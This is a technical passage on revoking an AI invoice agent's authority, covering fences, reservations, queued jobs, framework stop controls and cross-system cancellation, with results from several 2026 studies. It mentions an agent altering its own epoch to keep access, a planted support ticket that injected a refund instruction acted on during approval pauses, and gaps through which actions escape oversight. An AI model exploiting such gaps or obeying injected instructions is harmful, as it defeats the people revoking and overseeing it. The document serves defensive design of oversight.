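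Marking the identifier in a separate step would create another race. A July 2026 advisory in GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* listing describes an OAuth package that looked up an authorization code and deleted it in separate steps. Two simultaneous requests could both find the code before either deleted it, so both could redeem it. The same mistake would let the invoice agent use one reservation for two payments.

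A reservation limits the delay but does not remove it. Suppose the approval service issues one for C at 13:59:59.9. If it lasts one second, the agent can use it until 14:00:00.9, so the payment at 14:00:00.2 goes through despite the revocation. If it lasts 100 milliseconds, it expires at 14:00:00.0 and the payment service refuses the payment. The latest possible use is τ + 2ε after issue, as for any expiring credential, but τ can be much shorter because the reservation covers only one payment. The company should limit how many unused reservations an agent can have, since the agent could still use all of them after the revocation.

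Very short reservations can expire before legitimate callers use them. Santos-Grueiro measured this with 16 workers sending requests at once. When all the workers ran inside one program, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds, because it typically took 342 milliseconds for a reservation to be used after it was issued. With a separate program for each worker, 95.5% finished within 100 milliseconds on one cloud machine, and at least 99.69% finished within 300 milliseconds. A company should measure its own delays before choosing a reservation lifetime.

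Santos-Grueiro also compared reservations with other checks in 300 runs. In these runs, models prepared changes to a ticket, which is a record in a company's tracking system. The table shows whether the ticket service applied the change. Outcomes were the same in every repetition.

| What happened to the approval | No check | If-Match | Separate recheck before the write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
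| It stayed valid | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Its owner withdrew it before the last check | Applied | Applied | Refused | Refused |
| Its owner withdrew it after the last check | Applied | Applied | Applied | Refused |
| A fresh approval replaced it | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |

In these runs, every withdrawal came before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested later withdrawals only with a simulated clock. A reservation issued at tick 10 and expiring at tick 12 still worked after its approval was withdrawn at tick 11.

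According to Santos-Grueiro, another 2026 design, *CONTINUITY*, does check for revocation during a permit's lifetime. But in the same comparison, its permit for version 7 of a ticket also worked on version 8. A company choosing between the two designs would have to decide whether it is more concerned about late revocations or changed records.

### Fences

With a fence, the payment service stores the lowest epoch it will accept. Every request from the invoice agent carries the epoch in force when the agent received its authority, which is 7 for the payment at C. The revocation advances the agent's epoch to 8 and sets the service's minimum to 8. If the new minimum is in place by 14:00:00.1, the service refuses C at 14:00:00.2 because 7 is less than 8. If the new minimum arrives at 14:00:00.3, C has already committed.

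The residual window therefore lasts until the fence is in place. After that, the service refuses old requests no matter how long the network delayed them, even if every clock is wrong. The service must compare the epochs and commit the payment in one transaction, or C could pass the comparison just before the minimum changes.

The idea comes from distributed systems, where several machines share work and a lock determines which of them may write. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google system in which a machine sends the number of times anyone has acquired the lock along with each write. The file server rejects a write whose number is lower than the current one, which guards against delayed messages. Kleppmann's post calls such a number a "fencing token". In his example, a machine holding token 33 pauses for so long that its lock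 expires. A second machine gets token 34 and writes to the storage service. When the first machine resumes and tries to write, the service rejects token 33 because it has already accepted a write with token 34. Hazelcast's software includes a lock that works this way, and the company cites both Kleppmann's post and the Chubby paper.

Revocation differs from this example because the agent may have no replacement. Kleppmann's storage service gets the higher number from the second machine's write, but if the company just stops the invoice agent, a request with epoch 8 may never arrive. The revocation therefore has to set the minimum epoch directly at the payment service.

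The agent also must not be able to change its own epoch. Burrows designed Chubby's locks for programs that follow the rules, and Chubby's clients pass the lock numbers along themselves. An agent trying to keep its access could change its epoch from 7 to 8, so the epoch should be in a signed token or in a record that the broker keeps.

A fence is harder to install at many services than at one. If the invoice agent could pay through three providers, each would need the new minimum, and *W* would depend on the slowest provider to install it.

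### One complete justification

So far the payment service has checked only whether the agent's authority is still in force. That authority may depend on other facts, such as whether the invoice has changed since the manager approved it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes *commit-time authorization*, which requires five conditions to hold when the effect commits. The table applies these conditions to a $1,400 payment.

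| Condition | What it requires for the payment |
|---|---|
| Live grant | The manager's approval still stands and covers this payment |
| Current premises | The invoice is still the version the manager approved |
| Ready dependencies | Any step that must come first, such as confirming delivery, is complete |
| Exact binding | The supplier, amount and operation in the request match the approval |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled the agent or the branch of work making the request |

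The manager doesn't need to approve each payment. A standing rule can authorize payment of invoices up to $2,000 if the approval service uses it to issue a specific permission for each payment.

All five conditions have to come from the same justification. Santos-Grueiro illustrates why with two approvals for changing a ticket:

1. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. The ticket changes to version 8.
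3. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8.
4. The owner revokes approval 4, but approval 3 remains live.

| | Live at commit? | Matches the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A service that checks each column separately finds a live approval in one row and a current version in the other, so it applies the change. Both facts are true and correctly signed, but no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this *evidence pooling*. In the invoice example, a supplier might raise an invoice from $900 to $1,900 after the manager approved it. The head of purchasing approves the new amount, then withdraws the approval. Pooling the two approvals would let the agent pay $1,900, though neither approval currently authorises that amount.

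If *J* is a justification and *s* is one of the five conditions, commit-time authorization requires

∃*J* ∀*s*: *s* holds for *J*,

while the separate checks require only

∀*s* ∃*J*: *s* holds for *J*.

The correct rule requires a single justification to meet every condition, while the weaker rule allows a different justification for each. A service can enforce the correct rule only if every signed fact includes the identifier of its justification, which lets it reject a combination of facts from different justifications. Santos-Grueiro's threat model therefore assumes that issuers are honest and never reuse an identifier.

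The rule also avoids unnecessary refusals. If approval 4 were still live, the service could apply the change under approval 4 even though approval 3 was out of date.

Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, selects a complete justification before sending the request to the service. The service then repeats the check in the transaction that makes the change, or accepts a reservation there. The first check allows an early refusal with a reason, but only the step inside the transaction prevents the race.

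### Approvals in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the product did, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, Cursor showed the user a command to approve but hid its arguments. In Claude Code, approval for a plugin at one fixed version could allow the product to run the latest version of a branch with the same name.

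In the other five advisories, something changed after the approval but the approval remained usable. In one case, OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In another, it carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy.

Faster revocation would not have fixed the group of 12, because those approvals had never covered the effects. Those cases needed a better match between the approval and the action, which is the exact-binding condition. The advisories are not a representative sample, since 13 concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro decided which condition each one violated. Evidence pooling appears only in cases constructed for the study, not in any of the advisories, so it is unclear how often it happens in practice.

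### Tests of enforcement

LangChain can pause before a tool call to ask a person for approval. The version Santos-Grueiro tested did not check whether the approval still stood when the call ran. He gave five models ticket tasks in which the owner changed something between the approval and the write. In 23 of 25 runs, the agent reached the point where the change happened. LangChain then carried out all 28 unauthorised writes, while CommitGate's adapter refused all 28 in matched runs.

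The models had no turn between the change and the write, so telling them about the change could not have prevented the write. Only the software could have stopped it. Notices can help in other circumstances, as "What the design must withstand" describes.

In another case, each model issued two write requests together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, which made the second approval out of date without any outside change. LangChain carried out the second write for all five models, and the protected version refused it each time.

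Strict matching can also block harmless work. Each approval in these tests applied to a whole version of a ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read still caused refusals. A company could avoid many of these refusals by tying each approval only to the fields that matter, but leaving out an important field would let through changes nobody approved.

Santos-Grueiro also tested OpenHands, a program for coding agents, on two real bugs from the history of Requests, a Python library. After fixing the bug, the agent published its code through a release service whose owner could revoke permission for the production site. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a service that checked only the state of the code published all 12 changes for which permission had been revoked. All 12 passed the software tests, so the test results would not have revealed the problem. A service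 that also checked permission blocked every revoked change and published all 12 that still had permission.

After a refusal, these agents switched to permitted work in 11 of 12 runs, publishing to a separate staging site as the instructions directed. In the other run, the agent stopped. Qwen and Gemma rarely finished the tasks under any condition, so their runs provide little evidence.

The enforcement results in both experiments follow largely from the design, because the protected services refuse anything that breaks the rule. The tests still show that the checks work with existing software and don't routinely block valid changes.

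CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy. This difference excludes the time taken by the reservation, because both programs used one. The whole process, including issuing and using the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. That delay would not be a problem for the invoice agent, but the tests did not cover services in distant regions or outages at the approval service.

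### Services without an atomic check

Some outside services let a caller submit a payment but not attach an epoch, a reservation or a condition to it. The broker is then the last component that the company controls. It can use a single transaction to check the grant and record that it is about to send the payment, but it cannot control what happens after the request leaves.

For C, suppose the broker sends the request at 13:59:59.95. The revocation at 14:00:00.0 can't recall it, so the provider commits the payment at 14:00:00.2. The company can promise that no request will leave the broker under the old authority after the revocation takes effect there, and it can list every request that left before then.

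The company can't say when those requests will commit unless the provider guarantees a deadline. If the provider doesn't reply within 30 seconds, the payment may have failed, or the provider may still be processing it. The company should treat the payment as unresolved until the provider's records show what happened.

Limiting the number of outstanding requests caps the amount at risk. If the broker waits for a definite result on each payment before sending the next, the invoice agent can have at most $2,000 outstanding at 14:00. If the broker allows ten requests at a time, the maximum is $20,000. Sending one payment at a time slows the agent whenever the provider is slow, but that matters little at three payments a minute.

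The company can make a stronger promise if the provider supports version checks. It could create a control record for the agent at the provider and require every payment request to specify the record's current version. To revoke the agent's authority, the company would change the record, and any delayed request specifying the old version would fail. Pang and colleagues describe a similar technique for editing permissions, where each writer updates a shared "lock" entry and a write succeeds only if the entry hasn't changed since the writer read it.

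As with epoch counters, each agent needs its own control record, and ordinary payments should leave that record unchanged. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, 16 workers tried to change the same ticket at once. The first write changed the ticket's version, so the service refused the other 15.

A short-lived credential can also help if the provider checks its expiry when the payment commits. If the provider checks only when the request arrives, a payment can wait in its system and still commit long after the credential has expired. The three payments at D have the same problem in the company's own queue, as "Queued and scheduled actions" explains.

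## Queued and scheduled actions

At 13:58 the invoice agent put the three payments at D in the company's queue, to go out at 14:30. The queue accepted them because the agent still had authority to pay. At 14:30 a worker process will pay them using its own credential, which the finance manager has not revoked and other departments need.

None of the mechanisms described so far stops these payments, because the worker requests them with its own credential, which comes from a different grant. Token A's expiry at 14:07 therefore doesn't affect them, and neither does disabling the agent's grant and every token derived from it. Even if both gateways have received the revocation, it applies only to requests from the agent. A check inside the commit transaction also passes, because the payment service checks the worker's authority, which is still valid. A fence, the rule that refuses requests with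 an outdated epoch, doesn't block these requests because they carry no epoch from the agent.

### Forms of deferred work

An agent can leave work behind in places other than a queue. Zhu and Wang use the word *carrier* for anything that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority after the agent has stopped. The table gives examples from the company's payments.

| Carrier | Example | What sets it off after 14:00 |
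|---|---|---|
| Queue entry | Three payments wait for 14:30 | The worker |
| Timer | A schedule pays a supplier on the first of each month | The clock |
| Webhook, a web address that another system calls to report an event | A delivery report triggers a payment | The supplier's system |
| Retry | A payment failed at 13:59, and a program will try it again | The program's retry timer |
| Reservation | A provider has set aside $1,400 for a purchase | A message completing the purchase |
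| Remote task | Another firm's agent is ordering goods for the company | That agent |
| Job triggered by silence | A program pays all open invoices if the agent stops sending a regular signal | Stopping the agent |

Timers and webhooks can do more damage than queue entries because they can fire repeatedly. The entries at D can cost at most $6,000, while a monthly payment of $2,000 costs $24,000 a year until someone finds it.

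In the case described in the last row, the order of shutdown steps matters. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, warns that a program may start a task when it stops receiving the agent's signal, so killing the agent causes the activity the company wanted to prevent. The company has to disable that task before it stops the agent. If the signal keeps a necessary service running, a trusted replacement has to take over first. Heartbeat renewal has the opposite effect, because the agent loses authority when a signal stops.

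Lu proposes finding deferred work by keeping a record of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions it uses. The agents must not be able to change this record. A shutdown controller uses the record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. A separate verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions. The controller must also deal with saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If the record is incomplete, the company may have to stop unrelated tasks. Lu's article describes design patterns for testing AI systems safely and reports no experiments.

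### Three rules for a queue

The company could *purge* the queue by deleting the agent's entries at 14:00, or have the payment service *recheck* the original authority when each payment runs. It could also write the agent's current epoch into each entry and have the payment service refuse entries from an old epoch. The table compares the three rules in situations that could arise at D.

| Situation | Purge | Recheck | Epoch |
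|---|---|---|---|
| The worker took an entry just before the revocation | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| A retry list holds a copy of the entry | Pays, unless someone purges that list too | Refuses | Refuses |
| The manager restores the agent's authority at 14:20 | Entry stays deleted | Pays | Refuses |
| The payment service can't reach the record of authority at 14:30 | Entry stays deleted | Must wait or pay unchecked | Refuses, if the fence is already in place |

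The refusals in the first row depend on the worker checking in the same transaction that commits the payment. If it checks and then pays in a separate step, the queue has the same race as the payment at C.

The third row shows a weakness of rechecking. Once the manager restores the agent's authority, the old entries pass the check at 14:30, even though nobody has reviewed them. Under the epoch rule, they stay invalid, like PORTICO's old handles, until someone approves them again.

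The epoch rule works only if a trusted component, such as the broker, writes the epoch into the entry and the worker sends it with the payment. The payment service should refuse any request from the worker that lacks an epoch, because otherwise a worker that dropped it would again be paying on its own authority. With these checks, the payments at D lose their authority as soon as the payment service installs its fence. The residual window for the queue shrinks from half an hour to the time it takes to deliver the revocation.

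Purging still keeps refused jobs from clogging the queue. It is also the only one of the three rules the company can use if the payment service can't check epochs, but the company should then treat any entry a worker has already taken as possibly paid.

### Stop controls in agent frameworks

The software that runs the agent can also hold deferred work. Agent frameworks let an operator pause a run for approval, cancel it or give it a time limit, but a tool may still be working when the run is paused, cancelled or timed out. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls prevent effects in six open-source frameworks.

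The main tests were small workflows with no language model, because Khan wanted to know what a framework does with a given plan, whoever wrote it. Each tool added an entry to a log at the moment a real tool would have acted. Khan decided in advance which entries would count as violations. The table shows the results.

| Framework | Effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
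|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Not tested | Yes | Timeout reported only after the effect |

**Approval.** Suppose a workflow asks the finance manager to approve a payment on one branch while a parallel branch pays another supplier $1,400. The framework pauses only the branch waiting for approval, so if the manager then rejects the request, the $1,400 has already gone. All five frameworks that can pause before an action behaved this way. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

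In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval pause took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch. The manager can't prevent the same-step actions by answering faster, because they take effect before the framework returns control to anyone who could pass on the answer.

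When a paused step resumes, both versions of LangGraph restart it from the beginning. If the step pays a supplier and then asks for approval, it pays the supplier again once the approval arrives. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. The three frameworks that passed the test keep a record of completed work.

A tool running on a separate thread can finish after the framework has reported the run as cancelled to the caller. Tools written to be interruptible did stop in three Python frameworks, but LangGraph.js could not stop even these. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. OpenAI's software does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which avoids falsely reporting that the tool has stopped.

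Khan calls the results a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what the software does, and leaves the maintainers to decide which cases are bugs. This is fair for approval pauses in particular, since a developer may want parallel branches to continue, but there is a less obvious reason to want a cancelled payment to go through.

A more robust system helps only in part. Temporal is a workflow engine that records completed steps so it can resume after a crash. In Khan's tests, it didn't repeat effects when it resumed, but effects still occurred during approval pauses, after cancellation and after timeouts. Temporal's documentation describes its cancellation as cooperative, and a tool that regularly reported back to the engine received the cancellation and stopped.

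### How often models trigger the problem

An action can take effect during an approval pause only if the model requests several actions at once. Khan tested this with four models on three tasks that had often produced such requests in an earlier study. Each model ran 300 times while connected to a real LangGraph workflow.

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
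| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

The effect occurred in every run where the model requested the actions together. Khan expected this because the test workflow put the approval and the action on parallel branches. The 18% rate mostly reflects the choice of tasks. Across all ten tasks in the earlier study, GPT-4o combined the actions in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

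On more natural tasks, models usually make one change at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 71 of these turns, the model requested at least one change that would need approval, and none of the 71 also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

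A company can't rely on this habit, because the frameworks don't enforce it. When Khan gave GPT-4o five kinds of task that each needed two separate actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Attackers can also cause a model to request actions together. Khan planted a support ticket containing an instruction to issue a refund, and the four models tested requested the refund together with lookups in 121 of 400 runs. In all 121, the refund went through during the approval pause.

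Public bug reports give some independent support. Khan found 13 reports of related failures in three projects, including work that was repeated after a resume and a job that finished after it was cancelled. None describes an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's own tests.

### SoundGate

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each effect may go ahead. A tool has to submit its action to SoundGate and wait for a release before acting. The submission identifies the run, the action, and whether the action needs approval. For example, the action's key might be "pay invoice 4471", and it must stay the same if the framework repeats the step. SoundGate then applies these checks in order:

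```
if someone has cancelled the run:            refuse
if this action was released before:          refuse as a duplicate
if someone has rejected this action:         refuse
if the action needs approval:                hold it until a decision
otherwise:                                   release it
```

The four rules correspond to the failures in the frameworks. Holding an action keeps it from taking effect during an approval pause. Recording rejections keeps a rejected action from returning, and recording releases keeps a resumed step from paying twice. If a tool finishes after its run is cancelled, the check on cancelled runs blocks its payment, though SoundGate doesn't stop the tool from computing.

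These rules work only under complete mediation, meaning every tool that causes an effect must wait for a release. Khan's wrapper for Python tools is 22 lines long, but finding every tool that needs it is harder than writing it, and one forgotten tool can act without permission. Khan therefore used Linux to block tools' network connections to anything except SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of making a payment. Network rules don't cover tools that write files for other programs to act on, so those tools need separate restrictions.

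With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an effect during the pause. It also stopped the failures that Khan had found in each of the six frameworks. To check that it lets legitimate work through, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with immediate approval, and SoundGate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change, in conversations lasting 30 to 40 seconds. When SoundGate saved each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash couldn't erase a cancellation, the typical delay was about 7 to 11 milliseconds. In this mode, it handled about 12,000 actions a second with 128 callers at once.

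Khan also proved that the rules hold in a mathematical model of SoundGate, and found no differences between the model and the program over 12 million random operations. Earlier tests had found two faults, since repaired, one of which could release the same action twice. The proofs don't cover the wrappers or the network restrictions.

SoundGate would stop the payments at D only if the worker submits them with the agent's run as their origin. Cancelling that run at 14:00 then makes SoundGate refuse all three. If the worker submits them as its own run, SoundGate treats them as new work and releases them. So here too, the queue entry has to record the run it came from.

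### Cancelling a task on another system

The company can put SoundGate in front of its own tools but not another firm's, so if the agent has handed work to an outside server, the company has to send that server a request to stop the work.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for long-running work. When the agent calls a tool, the server can reply with a task identifier instead of a result, and the agent's program asks for the result later. To cancel the task, the program sends a `tasks/cancel` request. It must not use the ordinary cancellation notice (see "Six operations that resemble revocation") for tasks, so a shutdown script that sends only that notice will leave them running.

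A server must acknowledge a successful `tasks/cancel` request, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The task's status may stay at "working" after the acknowledgement and later change to "completed". The extension also lets the client delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request. That may be convenient for an abandoned search, but a company revoking an agent's authority should keep the record and keep checking the task's status, since the task identifier may be its only way to find out what happened.

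Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, handles cancellation similarly. Zhu and Wang read its specification as requiring an attempt to cancel, with no guarantee that the underlying work has ended. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes the operation only as cancelling a task in progress, and the operation returns a description of the task.

Even a status of "cancelled" would not show whether the task had created other work. An outside agent could have queued an order with a supplier at 13:59 and then stopped as requested.

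### Retiring an authority everywhere

Zhu and Wang's *root-scoped quiescence* is a way to establish that no such work remains. The root is the original grant from which the rest of the authority came, here the finance manager's grant to the invoice agent. Quiescence means that nothing can still produce a new effect under that grant. The agent's other work and the worker's jobs for other departments may continue.

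Suppose each entry at D carries epoch 7 of the agent's grant. The shutdown then takes these steps:

1. **Retire the epoch.** At 14:00:00 the authorization server marks epoch 7 as retired and moves to epoch 8. In the same transaction, it fixes the list of services that must take part and the list of messages already in transit under epoch 7.
2. **Freeze issuing.** From then on, the server refuses to create, delegate or enlarge any authority under epoch 7. The worker can still use the authority in its queue entries, because it received them earlier.
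3. **Fence each service.** The payment service and the queue each start refusing epoch 7. The payment service then writes a receipt for every payment that it accepted under epoch 7 before its fence and had not yet fully accounted for. If C committed before the fence, it gets such a receipt.
4. **Account for the remaining work.** Each queue entry must end up closed, already committed with a receipt, or moved to another valid authority. Each message in transit needs a final answer from its recipient.
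5. **Combine the evidence.** Each service signs a report on its own part, and a verifier checks the reports together.

The verifier then returns one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means that every service has installed its fence and that all the old work is accounted for. The company could get this verdict for D at 14:01, without waiting for 14:30, if the fence has closed all three entries. *Not quiescent* means that the verifier has found something that can still act or that broke the rules, such as an entry that can still reach an unfenced payment service. If the queue doesn't respond and the verifier has found no specific problem, the verdict is *indeterminate*. If it has found a problem, the verdict is *not quiescent* even when other evidence is missing.

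The six stages of Liu, Yu and Zhang follow one revocation to a list of gateways. Zhu and Wang also require an account of work that left those gateways before the revocation arrived.

### Two empty queues

It may seem enough to ask every queue whether it is empty. But suppose the company passes some payments from its own queue to an outside provider's queue:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:59:59 | The company's queue sends a $1,400 payment job to the provider |
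| 14:00:01 | The company's queue reports that it is empty |
| 14:00:02 | The provider's queue reports that it is empty |
| 14:00:03 | The job reaches the provider's queue |

Both queues correctly report that they don't hold the job, yet it exists the whole time and can still lead to a payment. Checking both queues again might find it, but by then the job could have moved to a third system.

Zhu and Wang avoid this by tracking each message instead of relying on counts or empty queues. Let *T* be the set of messages in transit that the authorization server fixed when it retired the epoch, *O* the messages that the services report having sent, and *B* the messages for which a recipient has given a final answer. The verifier requires

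*O* = *T* = *B*.

An answer is final if the recipient accepted the message into a job that its report covers, refused it at a fence, or let it expire under an enforced deadline. At 14:00:02 the $1,400 job is in *T* and *O* but not in *B*, so the verdict cannot be quiescent. If the provider has installed its fence by 14:00:03, it refuses the job on arrival. This refusal is a final answer and completes the account.

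The sets have to contain the messages' identities. If only totals were compared, a lost message and a duplicate of another would cancel out.

### Moving work to another authority

If the head of purchasing separately approved one of the payments at D, that payment may still go out at 14:30, but only once it no longer relies on the agent's retired grant.

Zhu and Wang store with each job every minimal set of approvals that would authorise it, and which of these sets it currently relies on. If either the finance manager's grant to the agent (*F*) or the purchasing head's approval (*P*) is enough, the stored sets are {*F*} and {*P*}. If the company requires both, the only stored set is {*F*, *P*}.

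When the finance manager withdraws *F*, a job that relies on {*F*} can continue only through *rebinding*. In one transaction, the system checks that *P* is current and sufficient, replaces {*F*} with {*P*}, and writes a receipt that nobody can reuse for another job. The supplier, amount and all other payment details must stay the same. A job that needs {*F*, *P*} has no other set to move to, so it must stop.

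The job doesn't continue just because *P* exists, and relabeling the entry doesn't count as rebinding, so the agent can't pass off its own work as the purchasing department's. VERA's rule determines which agents keep their authority, while rebinding determines what happens to jobs those agents have already started.

### Tests and assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation in 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a separate worker process scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the effect anyway.

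| What the controller did besides cancelling | Late effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Retired the epoch but installed no fence | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Retired the epoch and installed a fence | Refused in 2 of 2 |
| Did both, then restarted the system | Refused in 1 of 1 |
| Did both while another process still held old data | Refused in 1 of 1 |

The worker behaved the same way in the first three rows, so the comparison isolates the effect of the fence. It also shows why freezing new authority is not enough for D, where the work was already in the queue.

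Other cases covered missing evidence, messages in transit and rebinding. In the rebinding test, the second authority had itself moved to a new epoch, and the system accepted only that authority's current approval. In another test, a job that needed two approvals failed when it presented only one. All 17 cases gave the outcomes that Zhu and Wang had specified.

They also wrote a separate program to check the recorded evidence and tested it on 44 records they had falsified, for example by moving the sending of a message to after the epoch's retirement. The program rejected all 44, even though they had recalculated the hashes each time so that a mismatch wouldn't reveal the change.

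These tests show that the implementation follows the protocol in the chosen cases. Their effects were entries in a local file, and they involved no real providers, network requests or payments. Labels such as "MCP" and "A2A" in the test cases stand for types of service, so the results don't show whether an actual MCP server could take part.

The protocol's assumptions would be hard to meet outside a single company. It requires the full list of services and channels, a record in every job of the approvals it relies on, and a unique identifier and exactly one final answer for every message. Zhu and Wang show that if a service can provide neither a full list of its work nor a fence, no verifier can reliably tell whether the old authority has ended there, and the verdict stays indeterminate.

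The company can meet these assumptions for D if it runs the queue, the worker and the payment service itself. It would be harder if the agent had sent the three payments to an outside bank, scheduled for 14:30, because the bank might offer only a cancellation request, with no fence and no complete list of pending work. The company can avoid this problem by keeping future payments in its own queue and sending each one only when it is due, after checking the entry's epoch.

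## Combining the mechanisms

The company can combine these mechanisms in one design for the invoice agent. It runs the authorization server, both gateways, the queue and the payment service itself, and sets them up as follows:

- The gateways act as brokers. They hold the payment credential, and they accept token A only with proof of the agent's key.
- Every ten seconds, the authorization server sends each gateway a signed list of revocations. A gateway refuses all payments once its latest list is more than 60 seconds old.
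- Both gateways update one counter that limits how often anyone can use token A. At 14:00 five uses are left.
- Every request and every queue entry carries the epoch of the agent's grant. The payment service compares it with the lowest epoch it will accept, in the same transaction that commits the payment.

### The revocation at 14:00:00

The finance manager's revocation starts six steps. The table gives illustrative times for each.

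| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00.0 | Stop issuing and renewing | The authorization server refuses new tokens, renewals and delegations under the agent's grant |
| 14:00:00.0 | Advance the epoch | In the same transaction, the server retires epoch 7 and moves to epoch 8 |
| 14:00:00.5 | Tell brokers | One gateway starts refusing token A. The message to E gets lost |
| 14:00:00.8 | Fence services | The payment service raises its minimum epoch to 8 and writes a receipt for C, which committed at 14:00:00.2 |
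| 14:00:02 | Settle queues | The queue closes two of the entries at D and moves the third to the approval from the head of purchasing |
| 14:01:00 | Verify | A verifier collects signed reports from the payment service, the queue and the gateways |

At 14:00:20 the agent requests another payment, and the gateway that has received the revocation refuses it. The agent retries through gateway E, whose latest revocation list dates from 13:59:50. E accepts the token and forwards the request, but the payment service refuses it because it carries epoch 7. The sub-agent's copy of the token fails at both gateways because the sub-agent doesn't have the key. By 14:00:51, allowing one second for clock error, E's list is too old, so E refuses every payment.

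Only one payment, C, has committed on the agent's authority since the revocation. At 14:01:00 the verifier still can't certify that the authority has ended, because E hasn't reported and may hold an unfinished request. The payment service would refuse any such request, but the verdict stays indeterminate until E reconnects and accounts for it.

In this design, the fence would stop the agent's new payments even if neither gateway had received the revocation. Notifying the gateways matters more for services that can't install a fence, such as an outside payment provider.

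*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for systems of agents that includes a similar procedure. Its control software marks every delegation below the withdrawn one as invalid and notifies the programs that run the agents. These programs stop new work and report any downstream agents they cannot reach. The procedure then revokes external credentials where providers support this. That is too late for an agent that holds such credentials itself, so the company should revoke them at the start. In AOS, people also take over if the revocation exceeds its declared time limit, a rule worth copying.

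### Why renewal has to stop first

Suppose the company stopped renewal last. The agent could then get a new ten-minute token after the company had cancelled token A, as "Credentials that expire" describes. The new token would carry the current epoch, 8, and the fence refuses only epochs below 8, so the agent's payments would go through.

The verifier could also miss the problem. If it checks only for work under epoch 7, it finds none and certifies that the old authority has ended, even though the agent is still paying invoices. Zhu and Wang rule this out by separating the epoch counter from the grant. Advancing the epoch creates no new authority, so the agent can pay again only after someone makes a new grant.

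The company also has to wait until the fence is in place before it clears the queue. Otherwise, the agent could add another payment through E a moment later.

### Which mechanism deals with which item

The next table applies each mechanism separately to the five items from the original example. "Closes" means the item can produce no more payments once the mechanism takes effect, and "bounds" means payments can continue up to a limit the company knows in advance. Columns A and B cover requests made through the informed gateway.

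| Mechanism | A: agent's token | B: copied token | C: payment in progress | D: queued payments | E: uninformed gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry, with renewal stopped | Bounds | Bounds | Open | Open | Bounds |
| Shared limit on uses | Bounds | Bounds | Open | Open | Bounds |
| Broker that looks up a handle | Closes | Closes | Open | Open | Open |
| Token tied to a key | Open | Closes, except relays | Open | Open | Open |
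| Revocation lists with an age limit | Closes | Closes | Open | Open | Bounds |
| Fence at the payment service | Closes | Closes | Closes, if in time | Open | Closes |
| Epochs in queue entries, with a fence | Open | Open | Open | Closes | Open |

A company that controls its payment service should therefore start with the last two rows. Shorter token lifetimes are often easier to set up, but they don't help with C or D.

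### How many payments can still go out

Suppose an outside provider makes the payments and can't install a fence, so each gateway is the last enforcement point. A gateway stops accepting the agent's payments when it learns of the revocation, when the token expires by its own clock, or when the token has no uses left, whichever comes first. If *N* is the number of payments it accepts after the revocation, then

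*N* ≤ min(*u*, *q* · min(δ, ℓ + ε)).

Here *u* is the number of uses left, *q* is the highest rate of payments the gateway allows, δ is the time until the gateway receives notice of the revocation or refuses payments for lack of revocation updates, ℓ is the token's remaining lifetime, and ε is the most the gateway's clock may lag. The second term must be rounded up to a whole payment because a payment may arrive just after the revocation.

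The table uses *q* = 3 payments a minute, ℓ = 7 minutes and ε = 1 second. If a gateway is cut off but has a 60-second limit on its lists, δ is at most 62 seconds, because the clocks at both ends may each be off by ε.

| Gateway | Time left | Uses left | Most payments | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed after half a second | 0.5 s | 5 | 1 | $2,000 |
| E, with the 60-second limit | 62 s | 5 | 4 | $8,000 |
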